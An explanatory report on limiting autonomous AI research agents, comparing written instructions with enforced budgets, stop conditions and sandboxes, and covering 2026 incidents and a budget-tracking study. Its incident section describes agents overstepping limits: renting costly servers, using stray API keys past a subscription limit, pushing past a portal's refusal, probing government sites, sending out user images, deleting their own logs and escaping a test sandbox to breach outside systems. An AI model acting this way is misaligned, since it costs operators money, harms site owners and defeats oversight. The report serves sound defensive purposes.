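# Setting written limits on autonomous AI research agents: search budgets, stop conditions and permission gating

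## How a research agent works and where its limits are set

A research agent is an AI model that searches, reads and reasons in a loop, choosing each step itself, until it gives an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies offer such agents, and developers build their own from the same models. A person types a question and gets back a report with citations. To produce it, the agent may run dozens of searches, open pages that nobody has vetted and start other agents, all at the user's expense. People therefore set limits on how much it may search, when it must stop, what it may do without asking, how many other agents it may start and which sites it may visit.

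A written limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, and it works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit is applied by software, whatever the model decides. Even if both limits use the same words and the same number, the model can exceed the written one, while the software blocks it from exceeding the enforced one.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks a research agent which European countries restrict the sale of new gas boilers, and from what dates. The model cannot look this up by itself, because it only takes in and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the model's requests and can refuse them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement for Codex, OpenAI's agent for software and office work. Research agents follow the same pattern.

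The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's question. Software then splits this text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Providers also measure and bill use in tokens. The model outputs either a final answer, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a request to an outside function, such as a search for "gas boiler ban dates Europe". If the model requests a search, the harness runs it, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point, as Bolin notes, and the loop itself sets no maximum.

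Search agents commonly have two tools, which *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls search and browse. Search returns a list of titles, short snippets and addresses. Browse fetches the full text of one page. For the boiler question, the first search might return a news overview, which the model asks to open. There it reads that one government has postponed its ban, so it searches for the amended law, and that search leads to a ministry's page with exceptions for older buildings. Each step depends on text that the previous step retrieved, so nobody could have listed the steps beforehand.

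Larger systems divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts helper agents (subagents) to search different parts of the question in parallel. The lead agent reads their results and decides whether to start more. Each helper runs its own loop on its own prompt, and in Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

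### Why use is hard to predict

Every model has a context window, the most text it can handle in one call, counting both the prompt and the output. In Codex, each call starts without the earlier history, so the harness resends all of it, and the model processes the first search result again at every later step.

The totals grow faster than the number of searches. Say the instructions and the question take 2,000 tokens and each search adds 5,000. The model then reads 2,000 tokens on its first call, 7,000 on its second and 52,000 on its eleventh, when it has ten sets of results in front of it. Over the whole run that makes 297,000 input tokens. A run of twenty searches takes 1,092,000, nearly four times as many for twice the searching. In general, with *a* tokens of instructions and *b* tokens per search, *n* searches cost (*n* + 1)*a* + *bn*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens, and the second term grows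 with the square of *n*. (This leaves out the model's own output, which would add a little more.)

Real searches are about this size. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool* includes a sample response that used one search, 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens to answer a question about the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date.

Providers reduce this growth by caching the work already done on an unchanged beginning of the prompt, and they charge much less to reuse it. Bolin says that cache hits turn quadratic growth in computation into linear growth. The bill still grows with the accumulated text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and finds that rereading cached text was the largest item in every phase of the work, even though cached tokens are the cheapest kind. When the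 history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. A limit that the user typed halfway through a long conversation then lasts only if the shorter version includes it.

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair tasks and found that runs of the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread, a factor of 1.34 between reruns of an identical task description. Most reruns are therefore fairly close, and a limit is there for the few that use far more. Both studies measured coding agents, which work inside a fixed set of files. The open web probably widens the spread, but neither study tested that. Anthropic reports that from the same starting point one agent might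 search three sources and another ten.

Asking the model to estimate its token use beforehand helps only a little. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual tokens, and every model guessed too low. Human judgement of difficulty was also a weak guide. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. A cheap trial run works better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports that one eleven-cent trial predicted the spend on a new task, across other descriptions and effort settings, to within 36% in the typical case, compared with an error of 161% without any measurement.

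The extra spending also did little for accuracy, which rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly far more often. Liu and colleagues consider it often impractical to set an accurate token budget for this kind of work in advance, and they count tool calls instead. They also distinguish the budget, which is the most a run may use, from the cost, which is what it did use. For example, a run with a budget of 100 searches may finish after 14.

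### How long people let agents run

The best current figures on how people run agents come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors of Codex usage up to June 11, 2026. Most of the work was software, with research a smaller part. In the final week, 63.9% of people with individual accounts and 67.4% of those with organisational accounts never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7% never ran more than one at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. Agents counted as simultaneous if they ran in separate threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

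The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on June 11. At the 99th percentile the figure was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, because the measure adds together the hours of parallel agents. It includes pauses of up to 30 minutes but not longer ones. It also excludes runs that belong to a batch script, so it misses some of the least supervised work. OpenAI's staff are unusual in having no usage quota and knowing the tools well. Daily runtimes elsewhere are substantially lower, though over the period studied they grew by roughly 25% among the heaviest organisational users and 50% among the heaviest individual ones.

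The jobs are also getting bigger. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual users gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%, and 70.2% had given it a task of more than one hour. A model made these estimates from the text of the requests, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls them directional rather than exact. They also measure human time, which is a poor guide to how long the agent took. A person can watch one agent do a short job but cannot read every step when five agents are on day-long jobs, so a search limit that depends on that person noticing an extra search will not hold.

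### "At most ten searches", in three places

A limit can be set in the agent's instructions, in the harness or in the model provider's account settings. A limit of ten searches is a realistic example. Anthropic says one to three searches are typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons, so the boiler question could well reach that limit.

A search limit written in the instructions is only text in the prompt, so the model has to keep count from the history in its context. If the limit is ten and the model requests an eleventh search, as agents sometimes do, the harness runs it without an error. On Anthropic's service, that extra search costs one cent ($10 per thousand searches) plus the tokens for its results. Anthropic says developers can use the prompt to steer how readily Claude searches, but should set the max_uses parameter to enforce a limit.

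A counter in the harness checks each request before it runs. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, supplies such a counter with three settings for requests over the limit. If the limit is ten searches, the default setting blocks the eleventh, returns an error message to the model and lets the run continue. The agent can still open pages, and the model decides when to finish. Another setting raises a software error, which the developer's own code must handle. The strictest setting ends the run immediately, with a message explaining why. The developer also chooses whether to count per run, which resets the count when the user asks a follow-up question, or per thread, which carries it over.

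When the provider runs the search tool on its own servers, the provider enforces the search limit instead of the harness. If max_uses is set to ten, Anthropic's service answers the eleventh search with the error code max_uses_exceeded, and the model can go on to write an answer from what it has. Failed searches count towards the ten, although Anthropic does not bill for them. Newer versions of the tool by default search from inside a small program that the model writes to filter the results. If a turn takes several requests to the service, searches run this way in the earlier requests do not count, so the total can exceed ten. Anthropic's hosted agents have web search on by default and no max_uses setting.

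OpenAI offers a similar parameter, max_tool_calls, but it sets a single cap across all of OpenAI's built-in tools, and the service ignores calls beyond the cap instead of returning an error. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, one user reported setting the cap at five for a deep research model and often seeing more than 100 completed searches. A single complaint about older models is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to test any counter with a very low cap before trusting it.

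Account settings track spending rather than searches, usually by the month and across every run on the account. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls: an alert, which sends a notification while traffic continues, and a hard limit, after which requests fail with error 429, the web's standard code for too many requests. The eleventh search therefore goes through like the first, unless the account has already reached its monthly hard limit. In that case, the request that fails may well come from another run that is still within its own search budget. Calls to the model fail too, so the agent cannot write up what it has found. Enforcement lags slightly, so spending can exceed the limit by a small amount.

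The sums involved are far larger than the cost of ten searches. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's lowest standard tier is capped at $500 a month, which would pay for 50,000 searches if tokens were free. Anthropic also limits requests and tokens per minute, which slows a runaway agent but doesn't end its run. Both companies allow lower limits for parts of an account, which OpenAI calls projects and Anthropic calls workspaces, so customers can approximate a limit for one agent by giving it a project or workspace of its own. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a hard monthly limit for a single API key, the credential a program uses to access the service. Anthropic warns that a spend limit on its default workspace might not stop some usage, including sessions of its hosted agents.

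Of the three places to set a limit, only the harness can enforce a maximum of ten searches. Stating the limit in the written instructions is still useful because it lets the model plan its searches. Otherwise, the model may use nine of them on the first two countries.

### Five kinds of limit

A budget is the most of some resource (searches, page reads, tokens, time or money) that a run may use. A stop condition is a rule that says when a run must end or go back to a person, for instance after several searches in a row find nothing new. An approval gate makes an action wait until a person or an automatic checker allows it. A cap on helpers limits how many other agents an agent may start. This also affects the total budget, since five helpers with ten searches each can run fifty searches. An allow-list names the sites or actions that the agent may use and rules out everything else.

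Any of the five limits can be written as an instruction, enforced by software, or both, but enforcement covers only the actions that the software controls. As Bolin described it in January 2026, Codex puts a message in the prompt telling the model which folders it may write to and when to ask the user for permission. Codex also uses a sandbox, software that confines the agent's commands even if the model doesn't follow that message. The sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere run outside it and must supply their own safeguards.

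## What went wrong when agents ran without enforced limits

In the publicised failures of 2026, agents either spent far more than their users expected or reached websites, files or whole computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Most were coding or operations agents rather than research agents, but they run the same loop and depend on the same kinds of limit. The evidence ranges from billing exports and archived web traffic down to one user's estimate on a small news site.

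### Overspending

On May 9, 2026, an agent asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the routing technology of the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026), a network engineer who did not own the agent, reproduces the request in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent's user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's rented computing service, would expire.

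The agent did have a written limit. It told the DN42 administrators that its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, the shared folders where the network keeps its registrations. So it asked them to register it themselves. They declined and pointed it to the guide, and it replied that it needed its user's explicit permission. At that stage it was following its instructions closely, but it mentioned no rule about money.

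The agent also had full access to the AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It rented five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus services to spread traffic between them, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare. It then applied the same set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the servers and services. The operator noticed a day later, when the card charge came to $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Commenters estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

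Other people may have caused some of that bill. Lan Tian's post also covers what it calls "gaslighting" the agent, including efforts to waste its AWS traffic. However, the agent chose the servers itself, and any agent on an open network may encounter hostile people.

A budget alert would not have helped much, because AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ. The same lag hurt a three-person agency when thieves with a stolen key ran up a $14,000 charge for a single day. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. AWS records server launches within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, recommends alerts on those records and an account-wide rule that refuses large servers. Such a rule would have blocked the first of the five servers, regardless of what the agent's instructions left out.

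The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", but a better agent with the same key could still rent the same servers. DN42's members banned the agent and decided that only real people may take part.

An accounting agent at an unnamed financial company made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. The company had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change internal billing databases. One record contained a corrupted null, a marker for an empty field. The agent's formatting tool failed on that record, and the agent kept trying to correct it. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) takes the incident from the news site Help Net Security, which was covering a report on AI risks in business by Google Cloud and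 Mandiant, Google's security firm, so this account is two steps removed from the report.

Those figures come to more than four calls a second and about $3.30 a call. Nobody could have followed the run step by step at that speed, and a billing alert that came a day later would have been too late to prevent the spending. Churchill imagines a counter that stops the agent at its 200th call, which would have limited the bill to about $670 if all the calls cost about the same. He also wants agents to stop and call a person when they cannot resolve a tool failure. Neither measure fully deals with the disrupted transactions, since even 200 calls can damage a live database. To protect the data, Churchill suggests letting the agent propose ledger corrections and having a person or a second check apply them. He writes on the blog of a vendor, Workloft, and has a commercial interest in the subject, but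 the arithmetic supports his call limit.

The largest reported loss has the weakest evidence. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on July 10, 2026 a user asked Codex to check the user interface of one part of a product, using the GPT-5.5 model at a medium setting. The agent started 826 child tasks and switched to a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol/Ultra, with no confirmation prompt for either. The work expanded from the interface to servers, login, security audits, certification and release. The user was running an alpha (early test) version of Codex and had set no spending limit or alert. The user made the case public on September 26, with an estimated cost of $78,000.

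Cross cites no invoice. According to the same account, the agent had deleted most of its own logs, and the roughly 2,550 conversation threads the user recovered contained only summary data, so nobody can now reconstruct why the agent started the tasks.

The token figures are also hard to reconcile with the cost. Counters on the user's machine recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 tasks. Even if that group accounted for the entire $78,000, the price would be about 53 cents per million tokens. Another Codex user, whose billing records for the same month survive, paid about $7.30 per million. At that rate, 147.9 billion tokens would have cost over a million dollars. Lower prices for cached text might explain part of the gap, as might counting the same text more than once. The $78,000 is one person's rough estimate, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

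If the outline is right, a limit on the size of each task would have done little, because the estimate comes to about $94 a task, which is not alarming for a piece of software work. Cross cites the security company Forcepoint on what it calls "denial of wallet", where one ordinary request sets off hundreds of operations, each too small to trip a rate limit. An enforced cap on helper agents would have caught this incident early, since ten tasks at the average cost would have come to under $1,000. A single budget shared by the parent and all its child tasks would also have worked.

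*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) describes the case of a developer who posts on OpenAI's forum as dev112 and still has records of what happened. In mid-July, the developer divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions and told each to keep working until its batch was complete. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a fixed allowance. The developer's brief prohibited several things, including using the ChatGPT website. It did not mention OpenAI's API, which gives programs access to the models and bills by the token, because the developer had no plan to use it. But the sessions ran in a folder that also held a live application's settings file, with working keys for OpenAI's API and Google's Gemini models.

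One session wrote scripts that used those keys. On July 19 the scripts sent OpenAI 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. OpenAI's automatic top-ups charged the developer's card three times, for a total of $329.25. Google also charged for Gemini, but the developer cannot tell how much of that bill came from the agent because the live application used the same key. The calls did not appear in Codex's request log because the scripts made them as separate programs. The developer found the charges on the billing page.

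The developer says the session used up its subscription allowance and then wrote the scripts to get round the limit. The line numbers quoted in the post cast some doubt on that order, because the code for one of the scripts comes from the first lines of the saved transcript and the message about the usage limit comes from the last. The saved text may not start at the beginning of the session, or an earlier message may be missing. But the agent may also have been using the paid service all along. In that case, it used a key in its folder, which its instructions did not forbid, and was not getting round a limit.

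The subscription limit worked on subscription traffic but had no effect on a second route that OpenAI billed separately. The developer had assumed that Codex would ask before spending money, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had always done so for them. The new written rule forbids paid calls and tells the agent to record its progress and stop when it reaches a usage limit. The developer also disabled the keys in that folder, which is a stronger measure than the rule.

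The developer's account had a spending limit of $600 a month, but July's bill was $812.47. The developer cannot tell whether the limit failed or was only an alert. In April 2026 another user reported owing $563.88 after running an agent on an account with $5 of credit (*[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026)). Each report comes only from the person billed, and two complaints are not enough to judge provider spending caps.

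An agent that keeps repeating the same work can be expensive. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. He had asked Codex to revive a project after a software glitch erased his chats, and the agent kept reviewing the same data. He had not been checking on it because he could reach its computer only remotely, over a poor connection. He had set no limit on automatic top-ups, which came to just under $500, and he advises readers to limit theirs. When he asked Codex what had happened, it said the agent had taken his prompt, which Codex itself had written, "too literally". The charges are clear, but a model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused them.

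In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, another forum user describes how the agent looped for nine hours after being asked for a relatively small change to a project. It kept announcing the same fixes and compacting its history, and sometimes returned to problems it had already solved. The compacted history may no longer have shown which jobs were finished, but the user's description isn't enough to establish the cause. The loop used up a week's allowance. A fixed allowance at least caps the loss, unlike open-ended top-ups. A rule to stop after several rounds without a change to the files would have saved most of the week's allowance.

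Faults in the software around an agent can also cause extra use. From June 25, 2026, some Codex users saw their full allowance disappear after a single message. OpenAI reset allowances for all users and on June 30 published its findings, which Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Automatic code reviews had run too often, the software had split tasks wrongly and created extra ones, and failed jobs had retried in the background. Some usage figures were also wrong, so users could not rely on the display to see where their allowance had gone. No instruction to the agent would have prevented this, because the surrounding software was generating the work. Only a limit on total use, enforced outside the agent and its harness, covers this kind of fault.

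### Agents on other people's systems

In the case closest to everyday research, agents working on a question about school counsellors sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on June 17, 2026. The website publishes civil-rights data on schools. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found the traffic in the public records of a Portuguese web archive. They reported it in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, published through Transluce, a research lab that investigates the behaviour of AI systems.

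The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's test of web research. The question, which names the department's website, is which of four southern states had the most counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. All the data needed is public. The agents also made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's normal filters. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, quote a department spokesperson who said that its reviews had found no evidence of any impact on the website or databases.

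Cable and colleagues infer from the match that nobody had given these agents a hacking task. The agents' developer was probably grading them on whether they could find an obscure fact. More than 10,000 of the requests had a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fit the counsellor question. Huamani and Burke, reporting for the Associated Press, say only that the agents appeared to come from OpenAI.

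An allow-list of sites would have let all of this through, because the question itself directs the agent to the department's website. A budget is the natural remedy, but to protect a website it has to count requests to that site across all runs, because developers often have many copies of an agent attempt the same question during training. If 2,000 copies (the real number is unknown) each made 100 requests, a budget of 100 page reads per run would have stopped none of them, and the website would still have received 200,000 requests. The attempt on the filters needs a separate check, because even one request of that kind should be blocked.

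The counsellor question was part of a wider pattern of aggressive data collection, which Cable and colleagues found on websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, two other federal agencies and several states. The agents often used sites in ways their owners had not intended, and sometimes broke explicit usage policies. The team found no case in this data of an agent obtaining non-public information.

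On May 28 and June 9, agents sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of those requests tried to find or exploit weaknesses, and they seem to have failed. The behaviour resembled activity that the team had earlier attributed to OpenAI, but the team does not confidently attribute the Canadian requests to the company.

OpenAI itself disclosed on September 25 that its models had taken public information from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Huamani and Burke report that the company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information and no changes to the regulator's data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, recalls that former officials had warned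 a month earlier that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems unintentionally. According to Cross, OpenAI explained that the agents treated the sites as authoritative sources. That is believable, but it makes limits harder to write, because a good research agent is supposed to prefer official sources. The problem was how the agents behaved on those sites.

An Australian incident went further, if Cross's brief account is accurate. In June 2026 the portal of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds figures on the country's public health insurance, refused an agent's first request for access, but the agent went on to reach both public and non-public files there. Cross does not say what the agent was looking for or what the non-public files contained, so the harm is hard to judge. The missing limit was a stop condition triggered by a refusal. Many refusals reach the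 harness as error codes, so the harness can block further requests to that site after one refusal and tell a person. Without that limit, an agent may try to get around the refusal.

On the day of its SEC disclosure, OpenAI also said that agents had sent 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside image-hosting sites during training and evaluation, again according to Cross. The users had agreed that OpenAI could use their data to improve its models, but OpenAI had not intended the images to leave its systems. Most are now offline, and the company said it was working with the hosts to remove the rest. A budget on searches or page reads would not have helped, because the agents were sending data out, and 53 uploads would hardly show up in a count of 200,000 requests. The relevant limits are a short list of places an agent may send data, or an approval gate on every upload.

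The most serious incident began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got out of a misconfigured test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies disclosed the incident jointly on July 22, and a forum post by dev112 includes a summary. By July 28, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters there could be more.

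Accounts of the scale and timing differ. The forum post dates the escape to July 11, while Cross places the activity between May and July and reports that at least 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A cap on helper agents works only if a parent agent starts them and a harness counts them, so it would not have caught separate agents that found one another through a shared channel.

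OpenAI did have an enforced limit in this case, a test environment meant to contain the models, but a mistake in its set-up left a way out. The agents' task also called for breaking into things, so they are a poor guide to what a research agent would do by accident. For operators of ordinary agents, the lesson is mostly to check that limits work. An operator can try to reach a forbidden site from inside the sandbox before the first run, and can put a second barrier on the network outside it so that one wrong setting doesn't let an agent out.

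Also in July, OpenAI's coding agents broke into the company's own research infrastructure, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). In response, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks. It also cut one class of its computing allocation by 59%.

After the September disclosures, OpenAI said that it was reviewing its models' misaligned (unwanted) activity and notifying organisations whose systems might be affected. Altman described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents use the internet during training and evaluation. According to Cross, he also acknowledged that OpenAI had been slow to disclose some incidents and said it was prioritising the most severe. Cross also reports that on September 27 OpenAI paused training of its latest models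 for a review that it expected to last several months. Huamani and Burke's article, from the day before, mentions the review but no pause, so Cross is the only source for the pause.

Much of this activity took place while OpenAI was training or testing its models, when there was no customer to type "at most ten searches" or decline a permission request. Only OpenAI could have set the limits, and outsiders could not see whether it had. Transluce found the Education Department traffic because the agents happened to leave traces in a public archive.

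### Which limits were missing

Most of the cases lacked several limits at once. The table lists each one under the enforced limit that would probably have acted first.

| Missing or faulty limit | Case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on calls or money, checked before each action | Accounting agent, about $50,000 | A vendor's retelling of a Google Cloud and Mandiant report (Churchill) |
| | Codex agent that reviewed the same data repeatedly, just under $500 | The user's own account (Albergotti) |
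| | 200,000 requests to an Education Department site | Archived web traffic (Cable and colleagues) |
| Cap on helper agents | 826 child tasks, perhaps $78,000 | One user's estimate, second-hand (Cross) |
| Stop condition | Medicare portal, after a refusal | One news report (Cross) |
| | Nine-hour loop, a week's allowance | The user's own account (*Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*) |
| Approval gate | 53 user images sent to outside hosts | One news report of OpenAI's statement (Cross) |
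| Restriction on what the agent can reach or use | DN42 scan, $6,531 | A witness's post and a news report (Lan Tian; InfoQ) |
| | Scripts that used stray keys, about $453 | The user's account, with billing records (*My codex session hit its subscription limit*) |
| | Hugging Face breach | Company disclosures, through the press (Fortune) |

Some of these placements are debatable. A spending limit that worked instantly would also have stopped the DN42 agent, but AWS's billing data is too slow for that, so a ban on large servers comes first. The stray keys could go under approval gates, since the developer would surely have refused a request to start paid calls. But a gate built into Codex would have checked only the launch of the script, which did the spending afterwards.

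The overspending cases and the access cases mostly need different limits. An enforced budget would have reduced nearly every large bill, but it would not have kept the user images inside OpenAI or the non-public files on the Australian portal, because a handful of requests is enough to take either. A list of permitted sites can restrict access, but it would not have stopped the accounting agent, which did all its damage with tools and databases its owner had given it.

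Few of the accounts quote the agent's instructions. In the two that do, DN42 and the stray keys, the written limits did not cover what went wrong. One agent had a rule about code repositories and overspent on servers, while the other had a ban on a website and spent money through an API. Neither is known to have disobeyed its rule, so these cases are evidence that people fail to foresee what an agent will do. They provide little evidence about whether agents follow a rule that does cover the case.

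These accounts can't show how often agents overspend or stray, because none gives the total number of runs. Ten such cases would be alarming among a thousand runs but very reassuring among a billion. People also tend to publish unusual losses. A $500 bill can become a technology editor's column, while a wasted $3 goes unnoticed and a run that a limit stopped in time leaves little to write about. The forum has so much detail about the $453 case partly because the developer happened to have kept the transcript.

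The number of published cases involving OpenAI is also hard to interpret. The company has many users and a busy public forum, and outside investigators have looked through its traffic. Any of these would produce more published cases even if OpenAI's agents misbehaved no more often than others, though they may also be worse behaved.

The study by Bai and colleagues is weak evidence of how rare a bill like the one on DN42 is, at more than a thousand times the estimated need. They usually saw a roughly twofold spread between reruns of a task, but their agents had no cloud account to rent servers from and no stray keys, so they could hardly have run up such a bill. To establish a real rate, a provider would have to publish how many runs there were and how many exceeded some multiple of their usual cost, separately for runs with and without enforced limits.

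## Budgets on searches and page reads

An enforced budget would have reduced most of the large bills of 2026, but someone has to choose the limit. If it is too low, the agent runs out before it finds the answer, and if it is too high, it rarely stops anything. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues formalized this trade-off for agents that search the web and measured how accuracy and cost change with the budget.

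### The problem in symbols

A research agent usually has two tools, search (tool 1) and page reading (tool 2). The operator gives each its own budget, *b*₁ and *b*₂. On a question *x*, the agent makes *c*₁(*x*) searches and reads *c*₂(*x*) pages. The problem is to find the agent design that answers the largest share of questions correctly, subject to

*c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every tool *i* and every question *x*.

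The limit applies to each question separately. If the budget is ten searches and an easy question takes two, a harder question cannot use the other eight.

The cost of a question is

*C*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) + *c*₁(*x*)*P*₁ + *c*₂(*x*)*P*₂,

where *T*(*x*) is the cost of the tokens and *P*ᵢ is the price of one call to tool *i*. Liu and colleagues set both prices at a tenth of a cent. In one of their set-ups, the agent averaged 14.24 searches and 1.36 page reads at a total cost of 9.9 cents a question. The calls themselves account for about 1.6 cents of that, and tokens for the other 84%. The two parts are linked, because every call returns text that the model then has to read.

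Tokens make up most of the cost, but a cap on calls is easier to relate to the task because the number of calls determines how much outside information an agent can gather. A person can guess that comparing boiler rules in ten countries needs at least ten searches, but would struggle to guess how many tokens it needs. The harness can also count a search against the budget before running it, but can measure a page's length only after fetching it. Liu and colleagues concede that a realistic deployment has to manage tokens, delay and calls together, which their study does not attempt.

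Searches and page reads need separate caps because a page can be far longer than a list of search results. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a long page of documentation and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. Ten page reads could therefore add 25,000 tokens if they are average web pages, or 1.25 million if they are research papers. A joint cap of twenty calls would let an agent read twenty research papers, or run twenty searches and read nothing. The second problem is more likely, because the agents in this study opened only about one page for every ten searches when left to themselves.

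The operator also has to define what counts as one search. The search tool in the study accepts several queries in a single call, and each query counts against the budget. If each call counted as one search instead, an agent that sent five queries per call could run fifty queries on a budget of ten.

### Showing the agent what is left

Budget Tracker, the simpler of the two methods that Liu and colleagues propose, adds text to the agent's prompt and requires no training. Before the first step, the prompt describes the search and page-read budgets and how to behave as they shrink. After every tool result, the harness adds the number of searches and page reads used and remaining, so the model doesn't have to keep count from its own history.

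The advice depends on the share of the budget that remains:

| Budget left | Searches in the next step | Pages in the next step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2–3 | Explore widely |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused query | 1 at most | Check one critical fact, or finish |
| Under 10%, or one tool used up | 1 search or page read in total, and only if essential | | Finish, answering "None" if still unsure |

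With a budget of ten searches, an agent that follows this advice might start with three broad queries. That leaves seven searches, exactly 70%, so it can send three more broad queries. With four left, it moves to the second row and sends two precise queries, then uses the last two one at a time. The budget lasts five steps. On a budget this small, the bottom row applies only when no searches are left, because one search out of ten is still 10%.

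In the experiments, the harness ended a run when either budget ran out, whether or not the agent had a tracker. The comparison therefore shows how much an agent gains from knowing about an enforced limit, but not whether it would have kept to the limit without enforcement.

### What the tracker saved

The main test used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers take persistent searching to find. The table below shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the cost per question divided by the accuracy.

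| Set-up | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages read | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 10, no tracker | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Budget of 30, no tracker | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Budget of 100, no tracker | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| Budget of 10, with tracker | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the last two rows. With a tenth of the budget, the agent with the tracker was about as accurate as the agent without one, and it cost 31% less. Each correct answer cost about 53 cents instead of 79.

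In the first row, however, a plain cap of ten with no tracker gave the cheapest correct answers. Most of the saving therefore came from the lower cap, and the tracker recovered the accuracy lost to it. The tracker added 2.5 percentage points for 1.6 cents a question, or about 64 cents for each additional correct answer. Raising the plain agent's budget from 10 to 100 added 2.3 points for 4.7 cents a question, or about $2 for each additional correct answer. For an operator who wants more accuracy than the plain cap of ten gives, adding the tracker is much cheaper than raising the cap.

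The ranking also depends on the price of a search. A tenth of a cent is low for a search tool run by a model provider. Anthropic charges one cent, and a developer posting as Sharad on OpenAI's forum reported paying $1.19 for 119 web requests, plus tokens. If searches cost one cent and page reads are free, the same runs cost about $1.19 per correct answer with the plain cap of ten, $1.12 with the tracker and $1.79 with the budget of 100. The tracker and the plain cap then cost almost the same, and the large budget looks even worse.

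These are small differences on a very hard test. Across three repeats, the plain agent's accuracy with a budget of 100 varied by about 1.2 points either way, so 12.6% and 12.8% are a tie. The tracker's consistency is better evidence that it helps. Liu and colleagues tried it with three models on three sets of search questions, all with a budget of 100, and accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations.

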